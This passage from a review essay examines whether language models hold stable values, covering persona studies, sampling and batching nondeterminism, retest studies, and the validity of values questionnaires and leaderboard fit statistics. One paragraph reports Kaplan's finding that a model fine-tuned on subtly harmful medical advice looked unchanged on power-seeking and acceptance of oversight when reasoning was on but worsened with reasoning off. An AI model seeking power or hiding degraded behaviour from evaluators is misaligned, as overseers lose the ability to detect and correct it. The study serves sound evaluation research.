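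Trhlik and colleagues argue that the preferences a model reports are specific to a context, and that a model has a family of rankings instead of one. They treat the bare question as another context. It produced a formal style like that of a school essay, and only the Reddit post produced rankings that differed more from the rest. If they are right, there is no special reason to treat the neutral profile as the model's real one.

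People who think models have stable preferences could reply that a writing task is partly a role. A copywriter who drafts a Reddit post for a client may choose what Reddit users would choose, without any change in her own values. The researchers distinguish their tasks from personas because the instructions don't tell the model who to be. But their video script task requires the model to speak in the first person as the user, which is close to giving it a persona. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects.

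This reply explains some of the shifts, but they still matter. People often use models for such tasks, and a user who asks for a news article gets the choices the model makes when writing one.

The two studies also differ less in their data than in their conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations when they changed the wording or added irrelevant text. Trhlik and colleagues also found a high overall correlation, even between writing tasks, but they then looked at individual outcomes and ratios. A model's preference for saving lives over receiving money holds in nearly every context, but how many lives in one country it would trade for one in another depends on the context.

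### Two hundred personas with similar answers

*When Prompting Fails to Sway* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) found that a model's neutral profile is often hard to replace by giving the model a different identity, which suggests that the profile is not just one of many equally good ones. The study gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, randomly generated personas with attributes such as age, sex, country, religion and occupation. Each model answered a revised version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and a questionnaire on moral judgments as 200 different people.

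On average, about 60% of the answers to a question were the same option out of six, and for some questions more than 95% were. Over 90% of the personas of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet strongly agreed that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. About half strongly agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. Lee and colleagues conclude that models lean towards certain values, especially avoiding harm and being fair, and that a persona prompt can't easily override this.

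The paper's original title was *Language Models Show Stable Value Orientations Across Diverse Role-Plays*, and the version published two years later is *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (2026). "Inertia" is a better word than "stable", because the same result can count as stability in the model or as failure to play the roles. "Inertia" also fits the drift of Mixtral's Tolkien characters towards the neutral profile.

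One of Lee and colleagues' results looks stronger than it is. They repeated the test with three separate sets of 200 personas, and each model's average answers correlated at about 0.99 between sets. But averages over 200 respondents are very stable for people too. If the average answers to different questions differ about as much as individual people's answers to one question, two random groups of 200 people from the same population would give a correlation of

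1 / (1 + 1/200) = 0.995

That is as high as the models' correlations, even though the people in each group might disagree a lot. The concentration of answers on one option is better evidence because it concerns individual personas. How surprising it is depends on how much real people would agree, and most of them would probably condemn cruelty to animals too.

The personas also gave a model little idea of what the person cared about. One was a divorced, full-time employed Muslim farm manager, born in Macao and living in Italy, with the highest income level and only early childhood education. Better-defined characters can change a model's preferences much more. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13.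 *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared six personas and the ordinary assistant on 6,000 tasks. Only the evil persona's preferences ran opposite to those of several others.

### Choosing an option or writing an answer

Most of these studies infer values from a single letter. People usually ask chatbots for longer answers, which may express different priorities.

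Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on the PVQ-40 and on 1,613 everyday conflicts between two values. Mistral 7B never changed its answer to any PVQ-40 item across ten repetitions, while GLM4-9B changed its answer to every item at least once. But when the models had to respond in their own words, Mistral took the same position all ten times on only 10% of the items.

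| Model | PVQ-40 items with the same position in all ten free answers | Conflicts with the same position in all ten free answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-9B | 57.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 10% | 57.7% |

Mistral's perfect consistency on the multiple-choice version is therefore not evidence of a firm view. After small changes to the prompt, it kept its usual answer only about a fifth of the time. Some of the inconsistency in the free answers comes from responses that took no position, often because a model repeated the question.

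Du and colleagues also had a second copy of each model argue for a different answer over nine rounds. Llama 3 8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the conflicts after the first round. On the PVQ-40, it was the only model that didn't usually give way at once. The models' stated confidence had little to do with how consistently they answered. All four models are small, so these results may not apply to the much larger ones that most people use.

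Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers in five models of similar size. One of their 1,360 dilemmas is whether Emma should make her health status public. For the short answer, the model chose one of two actions, and the researchers inferred its priorities from the values behind each action, such as honesty and courage against privacy and independence. They updated these estimates with a method designed to rate players in team games, because each choice sets one group of values against another.

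For the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values it preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more important.

The two rankings were weakly correlated. Fine-tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models. The ranking also changed with the number of arguments, and answers with 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled answers with 5.

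The weak correlation between short and long answers probably overstates how much the models' priorities changed. Choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks, and a writer may open with the most persuasive argument instead of the most important value. The researchers also ranked 301 values, many with similar meanings, so small errors could easily change the order. Comparing long answers with one another removes the difference in task, and those answers were more consistent for everyday dilemmas than for public issues such as crime, guns and automation.

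## What do fixed weights hold constant?

A model's weights are the same whether it picks a single letter or writes twenty arguments, and whether it is drafting a Reddit post or a school essay. They hold a function constant, not an answer. For every context *c*, the weights *w* determine how probable each answer *a* is:

P(*a* | *c*) = *f*ʷ(*a*, *c*)

A model with fixed weights should give the same answer whenever a researcher repeats exactly the same context and always takes the most probable answer, however much time has passed. An adult can't be retested under identical conditions, because by the second test she will have aged and may remember the questions. This is a good argument that models are more consistent than people, but only when the context is repeated exactly. A model could answer "very much like me" when the context has an even number of letters and "not like me at all" when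 the number is odd. It would pass every retest, yet adding one letter would reverse the values it reports. Fixed weights alone therefore don't make a model's answers in one context resemble its answers in another.

### Why the same question can get a different answer

A model can answer the same question differently for any of four reasons: the software picks each token partly at random, the arithmetic comes out slightly differently, the context has changed, or the weights have changed after all.

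The temperature, *T*, controls how random the sampling is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. As *T* approaches zero, only the most probable answer is left. Answers can still vary at a low temperature. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 55% and 45%, a temperature of 0.2 turns these into 73% and 27%, and five runs will all agree only about 21% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this temperature when they asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict the emoji in tweets. The models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five runs, although both were very consistent in mathematics.

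A model with fixed weights can answer the same prompt differently even at a temperature of zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Computers round their results at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a chatbot's server handles many requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch can change how it carries out the calculation. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

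*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B always took the most probable token. When the same prompt ran alone and in a batch of 8, the two replies differed from the 58th token onwards. In batches of 32 and 128, the reply was the same as when the prompt ran alone. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, does not always prevent such differences. For a one-letter answer, rounding should matter only if two options are almost tied. It matters more when a model reasons at length first, because one different word can lead to a different conclusion.

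In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude models gave the same moral judgment on 97.5% to 98.8% of identical prompts two to four weeks apart, while a GPT model did so on 85.6% after only days. At those rates, Claude would change at most one answer on a 40-item questionnaire, and the GPT model would change about six.

In the same study, one part of a model's bias towards yes or no halved over seven weeks, while another part stayed the same to three decimal places. This change is harder to explain, since the model's recorded name hadn't changed and its reasoning was switched off. The data don't show the cause, but Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that providers update models under unchanged names. A provider can also alter a model's calculations without any new training, for example by rounding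 the weights, which made Mixtral's characters less stable. Researchers can check that a model's weights are fixed if they download it, but they usually have to assume so if they use it through a company's server.

### The same questionnaires five days later

In *Personality testing of large language models* (2024), Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić gave seven models the same personality questionnaires twice, five days apart. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and the others in June 2024. Llama 3 was the most consistent, with at least fair agreement between its two sets of answers on 17 of 21 scales. GPT-4 reached that level on only 6 scales and Gemini on 5. On seven scales, GPT-4's answers agreed less than chance would predict.

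The researchers state that nobody updated the models between the two tests, but they don't explain how they know. The claim is most plausible for Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights are public, although they used both through another company's website. It is hardest to check for Gemini, which they tested in Google's app. Google could have changed the model, or the instructions the app adds to the context, without telling users.

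The models could still have produced these results without any change in their weights. The researchers left them at their default settings, which usually include sampling, or picking words partly at random. They also told the models to "pretend you are a human", and reworded the request if a model refused. The instruction didn't specify which human, so a model that samples could play a shy person on Monday and a sociable one on Saturday.

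The agreement coefficients can also mislead, because they are unreliable when a model gives nearly every item on a scale the same rating. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both have a coefficient of 0 for public self-consciousness, or concern about how one appears to others. Their averages and standard deviations imply that GPT-3.5 scored 13 and 14 out of 21 in the two tests, while GPT-4 scored 0 and 13. GPT-3.5's scores could differ because it changed a single answer by one point. Scores can mislead too, since GPT-4 got the same conscientiousness score both times on one questionnaire although its answers to the individual items didn't agree at all.

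### Do models vary more than people?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* that people are far more stable than models. They gave four models several versions of two personality questionnaires 100 times each. Sixty people aged 18 to 30 answered the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The correlations between the people's two scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. The variances of the models' scores ranged from 0.97 to 14.6.

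These two sets of figures can't show whether models or people are steadier, because a correlation depends on how much people differ from one another, while a variance is in squared points on the scale. Wang and colleagues write that an individual person's variance is close to zero, but they didn't calculate it. The formula used earlier for how much one person's answers vary needs only the retest correlation and the spread between people. Squaring its result gives a rough estimate of that variance.

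The correlations come from the 60 participants. One can estimate the spread between people from the norms that Bodroža and colleagues quote for the same Big Five questionnaire, which come from an English-language internet sample.

| Trait | People (estimate) | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraversion | 10.2 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| Agreeableness | 13.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
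| Conscientiousness | 13.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Negative emotionality | 10.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Openness | 8.3 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

On this estimate, people vary slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B and about four times as much as GPT-4o. The participants may have been more alike than the internet sample, in which case the estimate overstates how much people vary. But GPT-4o would still vary less than people unless the participants' spread was only half that of the internet sample.

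The comparison is still unfair because people's moods, and perhaps their views, could change over the two weeks, while the models faced identical conditions every time. GPT-4o's average agreeableness score was also 57 out of a possible 60, which left it little room to vary.

Wang and colleagues report that they fixed both the prompts and the random seeds, which should have made all 100 runs nearly identical. Yet the models varied much more than that. Rounding is unlikely to produce variances of around 10, so the seeds probably had no effect or differed between runs.

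### A superposition of perspectives

If a model expresses different values in different contexts, repeated tests in one context can't show what its values are. Kovač and colleagues therefore describe a model as a superposition of perspectives rather than an individual with its own values. They use "perspective" to mean a context from which the model simulates behaviour. The training texts come from many people and communities with different values, and the prompt determines which perspective the model takes.

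Text can have a perspective without a character behind it. A log file written by a machine has one, and so does computer code that thousands of people have worked on. On this view, every prompt has a perspective, if only because it has to be in some language. Fine-tuning still leaves the model with more than one perspective, because the people who rate its replies have different backgrounds.

The term "superposition" comes from quantum physics, in which a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. The comparison with language models is loose, because a physicist who immediately repeats the measurement finds the particle in the same state, while a model's next conversation normally starts afresh. The earlier conversation leaves the model unchanged, and the same function receives a new context.

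### A value core

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger study, of 106 models, and reached a different conclusion. They asked each model 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each against 625 backgrounds, for a total of roughly 150,000 queries per model. The backgrounds vary four aspects of a situation (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy), each at five levels of pressure. They then converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values, using five language models to decide which questions bear on which values.

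A model's scores across all these queries form a cloud of points. Many of the clouds were narrower than any national group's, and most lay outside the range of human populations. The two most different national groups were 0.484 apart on the paper's measure of distance, and most models were further than that from their closest country. About 92% of this gap comes from the position of the cloud's centre, which Zhang and colleagues call a value core, and the rest comes from differences in the cloud's size and shape.

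The scoring makes the clouds somewhat more compact. A model's score for a question is the average of all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, so it has no sampling noise. A person in the survey gave only one answer to each question, and that answer may have depended partly on chance.

To explain how values move around the core, the researchers break a model's scores down into parts:

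value scores = neutral profile + shift from context + shift from reasoning + remainder

For a pressure of intensity *p*, between 0 and 1, the size of the shift from context is

shift = χ*p* − γ*p*²

Here χ measures how strongly a value responds to low pressure, and γ measures how quickly the response levels off as pressure rises.

Power, stimulation and hedonism varied most with context. Benevolence and universalism hardly changed, perhaps because developers train chat models to be helpful and fair in every situation. Social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six.

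The findings on power are inconsistent, however. In a separate test of two small models, Zhang and colleagues classify power as a value that only further training can shift. Yet they also report that a prompt raised Qwen2.5 7B's power score from 0.44 to 0.85, and that a prompt was enough to shift power in both models in a check on new data. Tradition resisted change more clearly. Neither prompts nor reasoning shifted it enough to meet the researchers' threshold in either model, and the further training they tried also fell short for Qwen2.5 7B.

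Reasoning had a smaller effect on the average scores. Telling the models to think step by step raised hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered power by 0.014. It also made the models less responsive to context overall, with the paper's measure falling from 1.58 to 1.39, a drop of 12% (the paper gives 8%). Only the response to risk became stronger, by 13%.

Tosato and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made answers more variable. But they compared repeated runs of the same prompt, so the two results are compatible. Reasoning can make each run less predictable and still weaken the effect of the situation the prompt describes.

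### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both accounts describe the same function. The core is the average of a model's scores across many contexts, and the differences between contexts are what Kovač and colleagues mean by a change of perspective. Any set of scores has an average, so even a model whose values change completely from one context to the next has a core in this sense. The value-core account is informative only if the scores stay close enough to the average to predict the model's answers in a new context.

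The result may depend on which contexts a study includes. All 625 backgrounds follow one template, with a description of a situation, a survey question and a list of answers. Kovač and colleagues also changed the format of the question, and presenting it as C++ code produced the largest shift. The clouds of answers might be much wider if they included code, chess games and Reddit posts. A direct test would give the same models both kinds of context and check whether their answers after a game of chess fall inside the cloud from the 625 backgrounds.

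The accounts also differ on the neutral profile. Zhang and colleagues treat it as the model's underlying disposition and measure it with an empty system prompt (the instructions that usually come before a conversation) and no reasoning. Kovač and colleagues treat an empty prompt as one more context. The equation would work just as well with the model's answers in a school essay as the starting point, so it doesn't show which view is right. Characters drift towards the neutral profile in long conversations, which is better evidence that the profile is special.

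A model may also keep the order of its priorities while the context changes how strictly it applies them. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compared models' moral judgments in different languages and found an average correlation of 0.88 between the rankings of moral priorities. The models applied much the same priorities in Chinese, but more leniently.

### When the weights do change

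A new version of a model has new weights, so it is a different function even if it keeps the old name. Zhang and colleagues report that successive versions have different value profiles. Their results for four OpenAI models, in order of release, show both change and continuity.

| Model | Three highest values | Distance from the human average | Spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Stimulation, self-direction, hedonism | 1.08 | 0.099 |
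| GPT-4o | Stimulation, universalism, achievement | 0.95 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stimulation, hedonism, self-direction | 1.03 | 0.080 |
| GPT-5 | Stimulation, hedonism, universalism | 0.97 | 0.150 |

Stimulation ranks first in all four, while the second and third values change. Models at similar distances from the human average can still have different profiles, because they can deviate from it in different directions.

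Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the clouds become denser with each generation, most clearly between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Their figures for spread don't show a steady trend, because GPT-5 has the widest cloud of the four models in the table. They measured spread on a two-dimensional map of the ten values, which can distort distances, so small differences may mean little.

The researchers also compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Fine-tuning moved the centre of the cloud in every case, but it brought Qwen models closer to the human average and took earlier Llama models in a rather different direction. So more training doesn't necessarily make a model's values more human.

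*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks such changes during training, using small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and topics such as climate change and family relationships. Changes in the models' stances on climate change ranged from −0.41 to 0.42 on the paper's measure, depending on the training method and the stance. A model's stance on a topic can therefore shift a lot or hardly at all, in either direction, depending on how a developer trains it.

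Evidence on released models is mixed. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes a two-week test of GPT-3.5 Turbo that happened to cover two versions of the model. Its average Big Five scores didn't change significantly. Kaplan lists studies that did find changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. When they put the same questions to the same version again, only 2.8% and 7.0% of the answers differed. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. These studies measured behaviour and performance, so they don't show how far the models' rankings of the ten values moved.

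Changing the weights doesn't always visibly change the answers either. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B further on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested whether the model sought more resources or power for itself, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the advice had been harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose. A researcher who gave a questionnaire only with reasoning switched on could therefore find no difference between two versions that answer quite differently without it.

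## Do a model's questionnaire answers measure its values?

A model can give the same answers to a values questionnaire every time even if those answers have little to do with its values. It may give the reply that its training rewarded on an item's topic, or it may favour the answer option labelled with a particular letter. Psychologists call a questionnaire valid when its scores mean what researchers take them to mean, and a high stability coefficient doesn't establish validity.

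In *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), Lin explains that validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the questionnaire itself. A questionnaire that works for people may therefore not work for a model. On one strict definition, a score measures an attribute only if the respondent has that attribute and a change in it causes a change in the score. Lin gives examples of how easily other factors can change a model's answers. When researchers relabelled the options in a set of moral dilemmas from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the GPT models' preferences reversed. Models may also agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

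### Two checks on the structure of the answers

Psychologists can't observe a person's values directly, so they check whether many people's answers are related as the theory predicts. For example, someone who identifies with one portrait of a benevolent person should tend to identify with the other portraits of benevolent people, and less with the portraits about power.

Multidimensional scaling turns the correlations between items into a map. Items that people answer alike go close together, items that they answer in opposite ways go far apart, and the map should then show Schwartz's circle. Forty items rarely fit perfectly on a flat map. The misfit is called stress:

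stress = √(Σ(*d* − δ)² / Σ*d*²)

Here *d* is the distance between two items on the map, δ is the distance that their correlation implies, and the sums cover all pairs of items. If every distance were off by 15%, the stress would be 0.15. The Flowers Team, which applies both checks to the models on its leaderboard, counts a stress of 0.05 as good, 0.1 as fair and 0.2 as poor.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests a more exact claim, that each answer depends on one underlying value plus an error specific to that item. If two items depend on benevolence with strengths of 0.8 and 0.7, they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researcher estimates the strengths that fit best, then compares the predicted correlations with the observed ones. Three indices summarise the result:

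- **CFI** (comparative fit index) is the share of the misfit that disappears when one replaces a model in which all items are unrelated with the theory's model. Above 0.90 is acceptable.
- **RMSEA** (root mean square error of approximation) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. Below 0.05 is good and below 0.08 reasonable.
- **SRMR** (standardized root mean square residual) is the typical gap between a predicted and an observed correlation, with the same thresholds as RMSEA.

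The formula for RMSEA is

RMSEA = √((χ² − *df*) / (*df* × (*N* − 1)))

where χ² measures the total misfit, *df* is the number of degrees of freedom and *N* is the number of respondents. For benevolence and universalism in a sample of 602 German students, χ² was 97.4 with 18 degrees of freedom, which gives 0.086, slightly above the threshold.

### No model on the leaderboard fits well

The German students were among 1,204 people in Germany and Poland who answered the PVQ-40 for Cieciuch and Davidov's *A comparison of the invariance properties of the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21* (2012). Like the Flowers Team, the researchers analysed the four higher-order groups of values separately. The table shows the range of their results next to some of the leaderboard's scores.

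| | Threshold | Students | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Dummy entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CFI | above 0.90 | 0.913 to 0.971 | 0.845 | 0.707 | 0.376 |
| RMSEA | below 0.08 | 0.055 to 0.086 | 0.148 | 0.287 | 0.592 |
| SRMR | below 0.08 | 0.034 to 0.076 | 0.100 | 0.248 | 0.622 |
| Stress | 0.1 fair, 0.2 poor | – | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.293 |

Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the best factor-analysis scores of all 31 models but misses all three thresholds. Llama 3.3 70B keeps its characters in order almost exactly as well, but its factor-analysis scores are much worse. Its stress is the lowest on the leaderboard and not far from the 0.13 that *Establishing circularity* reports for people on a different questionnaire, one about values at work.

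The comparison with the students disadvantages the models more than it appears to. Cieciuch and Davidov got their figures after adjusting the analysis to the data. They dropped six of the 40 items, let the errors of five pairs of items correlate, and merged tradition with conformity because the analysis didn't work properly when they were separate. The Flowers Team describes no such adjustments. It also used only 50 simulated characters, compared with 602 students per country, and small samples tend to make the fit look worse.

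The dummy entry's scores suggest another problem. The entry seems to answer at random, so its answers should be almost uncorrelated. The theory's model should then fit them with little error, giving an RMSEA close to 0 rather than 0.592. A likely explanation is that the analysis often fails to produce a result and the leaderboard then enters the worst possible score, which is 0 for CFI and 1 for the other two indices.

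The other scores fit this explanation. If SRMR averages 0.05 whenever the analysis works, the analysis would have to fail about 5% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 21% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to produce the published SRMR averages. In the remaining cases, both models would have a CFI of about 0.89 and an RMSEA of about 0.10, close to the thresholds. The leaderboard's averages may therefore reflect how often the analysis fails more than how badly the answers fit when it works.

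Even a perfect fit would only show that the characters' answers are related to one another in the way people's answers are. A model could produce this pattern by learning from text about people which values usually go together.

### Beggars, lost bags and prayer

Another way to check validity is to test whether the scores predict anything besides more questionnaire answers. In the 2024 study, Kovač and colleagues also gave the models three behavioural tasks, each after the same short conversations that preceded the questionnaire.

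In the first, a Tolkien character with ten silver coins meets a hungry beggar and decides how many to give. The researchers used 100 beggars, 20 from each of five races such as elves and orcs. In the second, the character finds a lost bag of gold with the owner's name on it. The options range from keeping all the gold to travelling for up to a month to return it. In the third, a famous person plans a schedule and decides how much time to give to prayer, meditation or reading holy texts, from none to a few hours a day.

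| Task | Most stable model | Rank-order correlation between topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for religion | Qwen 72B | 0.68 |
| Donating | Mixtral (instruction-tuned) | 0.31 |
| Returning the bag | GPT-3.5, late 2023 | 0.16 |

The religion task was probably the easiest because a model needs only general knowledge to rank a group that includes two popes, the Dalai Lama and Joseph Stalin. It is much less obvious whether Legolas would give an orc more coins than Gimli would.

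The researchers then correlated the characters' questionnaire scores with their donations. In the more stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less, as the theory predicts. But the correlations were weak. Even the correlation between Mixtral's benevolence scores and its donations was below 0.3.

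Much of this weakness may come from instability. If two measures are related only through lasting differences between the characters, their correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their own stabilities. For Mixtral, that is roughly

√(0.43 × 0.31) = 0.37

A correlation just under 0.3 would be most of the maximum possible. That maximum is approximate because 0.43 is an average over all ten values, and because the researchers compared scores and donations that both followed the same conversation, which may have pushed them in the same direction.

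People's values don't predict single responses very strongly either. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset called Value Portrait, for which 681 people rated how similar 520 written responses were to their own thinking. The dataset links a response to a value if people's ratings of the response have a correlation of at least 0.30 with how strongly they hold the value. Only 286 links reached that level, so at least 234 of the responses (45%) had no link to any of the ten values. Rating a response differs from giving money away, and the donations were averages over 20 beggars, which should make them easier to predict. But a correlation below 0.3 isn't by itself evidence that a model's answers and choices are unrelated.

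### Questionnaire answers and replies to users

Song and colleagues tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict how they reply to ordinary users. They gave the PVQ-40, its 21-item version and two Big Five questionnaires to eight open models from four families, with between 4 billion and 235 billion weights. They then took 104 real requests for advice or opinions, each with five responses from Value Portrait, and calculated how likely each model was to write each response. A model's score for benevolence, for example, is the average log-probability of the responses linked to benevolence.

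| Rankings compared | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Values: PVQ-40 and 21-item version | 0.74 |
| Values: PVQ-40 and replies to users | 0.31 |
| Traits: long and short Big Five questionnaires | 0.77 |
| Traits: long Big Five questionnaire and replies to users | 0.26 |

The averages combine models with very different results. The correlation between the PVQ-40 and the replies was 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B but −0.08 for Qwen3 30B. Power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40 in all eight models, and hedonism ranked lower.

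Answers to items about the same value were also much more alike on the questionnaire than in the replies. The value an item measures accounted for 53% of the variation in PVQ-40 scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. In the replies, it accounted for about 4%, no more than expected by chance.

Song and colleagues think that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can identify what the items measure. When asked whether an item measures a given value or trait, the models scored 0.69 to 0.83, depending on the questionnaire, where 1 is perfect. They scored 0.09 for the Value Portrait responses. A model that recognises an item about helping others can give the approving answer its training encourages, even if it behaves differently elsewhere.

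To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained fell from 49% to 24% for personality. For values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, and in just five of the eight models, so the evidence for values is weak. But the models could still recognise the rewritten value items almost as well as the originals (0.63 compared with 0.70), so the rewriting removed few of the cues.

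Training to follow instructions had a clearer effect. In four pairs of models, it raised the share explained from 42% to 61% on the original PVQ-40 but left it at about 45% on the rewritten items.

### Is the probability of a reply a better measure?

The low agreement could also come from the new measure. The probability of a whole response depends on its length and style as well as its values. If each word piece has a probability of one half, a response with 20 extra pieces is about a million times less likely. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average per word piece to adjust for length, and the gap remained. But a model may still assign a low probability to a kind response because its wording differs from what the model would usually produce.

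Even people's ratings of the Value Portrait responses are only loosely organised by value. When the researchers used human ratings in place of probabilities, the value behind a response explained 8% of the variation, compared with 2% expected by chance. The models didn't show this pattern, but in people it is still far weaker than the structure of the PVQ-40. People's questionnaire answers did predict which responses they identified with, so there was reason to expect some agreement in models.

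The results for personas are also hard to interpret. Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as a man or a woman, a young or an old person, someone on the left or the right, and someone with or without a university education. They compared the changes in values with differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. On a scale from −1 (the opposite pattern of changes) to 1 (the same pattern), the average score was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 and −0.03 for the replies.

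In the replies, opposite personas had scores with opposite signs, at −0.59 for men and 0.62 for women, and −0.69 for the right and 0.65 for the left. Real men and women differ from the average in opposite directions, so we would expect such scores if both personas had changed the replies in much the same way. The models may have reacted to being given a persona and hardly at all to which persona it was.

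The personas mostly changed the questionnaire scores in the right direction, but by too much. Relative to the spread of the ten values, the changes were at least three times as large as the differences between real groups.

### Telling a model what to value

Other researchers have found human-like patterns after giving models suitable instructions. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six models a newer, 57-item version of the portrait questionnaire, with all the items in one conversation. They repeated this 300 times for each kind of prompt. One prompt had only the usual instructions. Others added a name, a few demographic details or a short character sketch that the model had written. In the "value anchor" prompt, they told the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws.

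The researchers made a map of the 19 values in the later version of Schwartz's theory, rotated and scaled it to match a map based on 53,472 people, and measured the remaining distance. A distance of 0 would mean identical maps. These are the results at a temperature of zero:

| Model | Usual instructions | Name | Demographic details | Character sketch | Value anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
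| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The value anchor works because it also changes the model's ratings of values it doesn't mention. Ratings of neighbouring values on the circle rise too, and those of opposite values fall, roughly along a smooth wave. The prompt contains no instructions for rating these other values, so the model must have learned how they are related. With the usual instructions, the models either gave almost the same answers every time or gave inconsistent answers to items about the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that one can't treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities.

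That conclusion is slightly too strong. The map, like the rank-order coefficient across shuffled answer options, depends on differences between respondents, so one person with stable values who filled in the questionnaire 300 times would also produce a poor map.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, extended the approach from values to behaviour. They told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and added a short definition of that value. The models then answered the PVQ-40 and, separately, five tests covering donations, a charity game, helpfulness, everyday behaviour and the Big Five. For each test, they calculated how strongly each value correlated with each behaviour, then compared this pattern with the one in human studies. Averaged over the models, the correlation between the model and human patterns was 0.78 for the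 charity game, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.39 for helpfulness.

These figures don't show that values predict behaviour as strongly in models as in people. If three correlations were 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1 in people and 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4 in a model, the patterns would match perfectly even though the model's correlations were four times as strong. Most of the behaviour tests are also questionnaires. The same instruction came before both the values questionnaire and the behaviour test, so a model's answers to the two could correlate just because it followed the instruction each time.

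Yehudai and colleagues also tried a harder version, in which the model saw a completed PVQ-40 instead of a description of a value. It had to work out the person's priorities from the answers and then behave accordingly. The average match with human patterns fell from 0.59 to 0.42, but the models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B's match rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

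The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Rozen et al. and Yehudai et al. show that models can simulate people with known priorities, at least on tests that resemble questionnaires. Song et al. show that a questionnaire is a poor guide to how likely an ordinary model is to give particular replies. Lin argues that the evidence researchers need depends on the claim they make. Matching human answers supports the claim that a model can simulate people, but doesn't show that the model has values of its own.

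### Sorting 140 statements

Rating scales let a respondent approve of everything. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking 35 people and 12 models to prioritize 140 moral statements. The people sorted the statements into nine columns of fixed size, with only eight allowed in the top column and eight in the bottom. Each model ranked all the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns.

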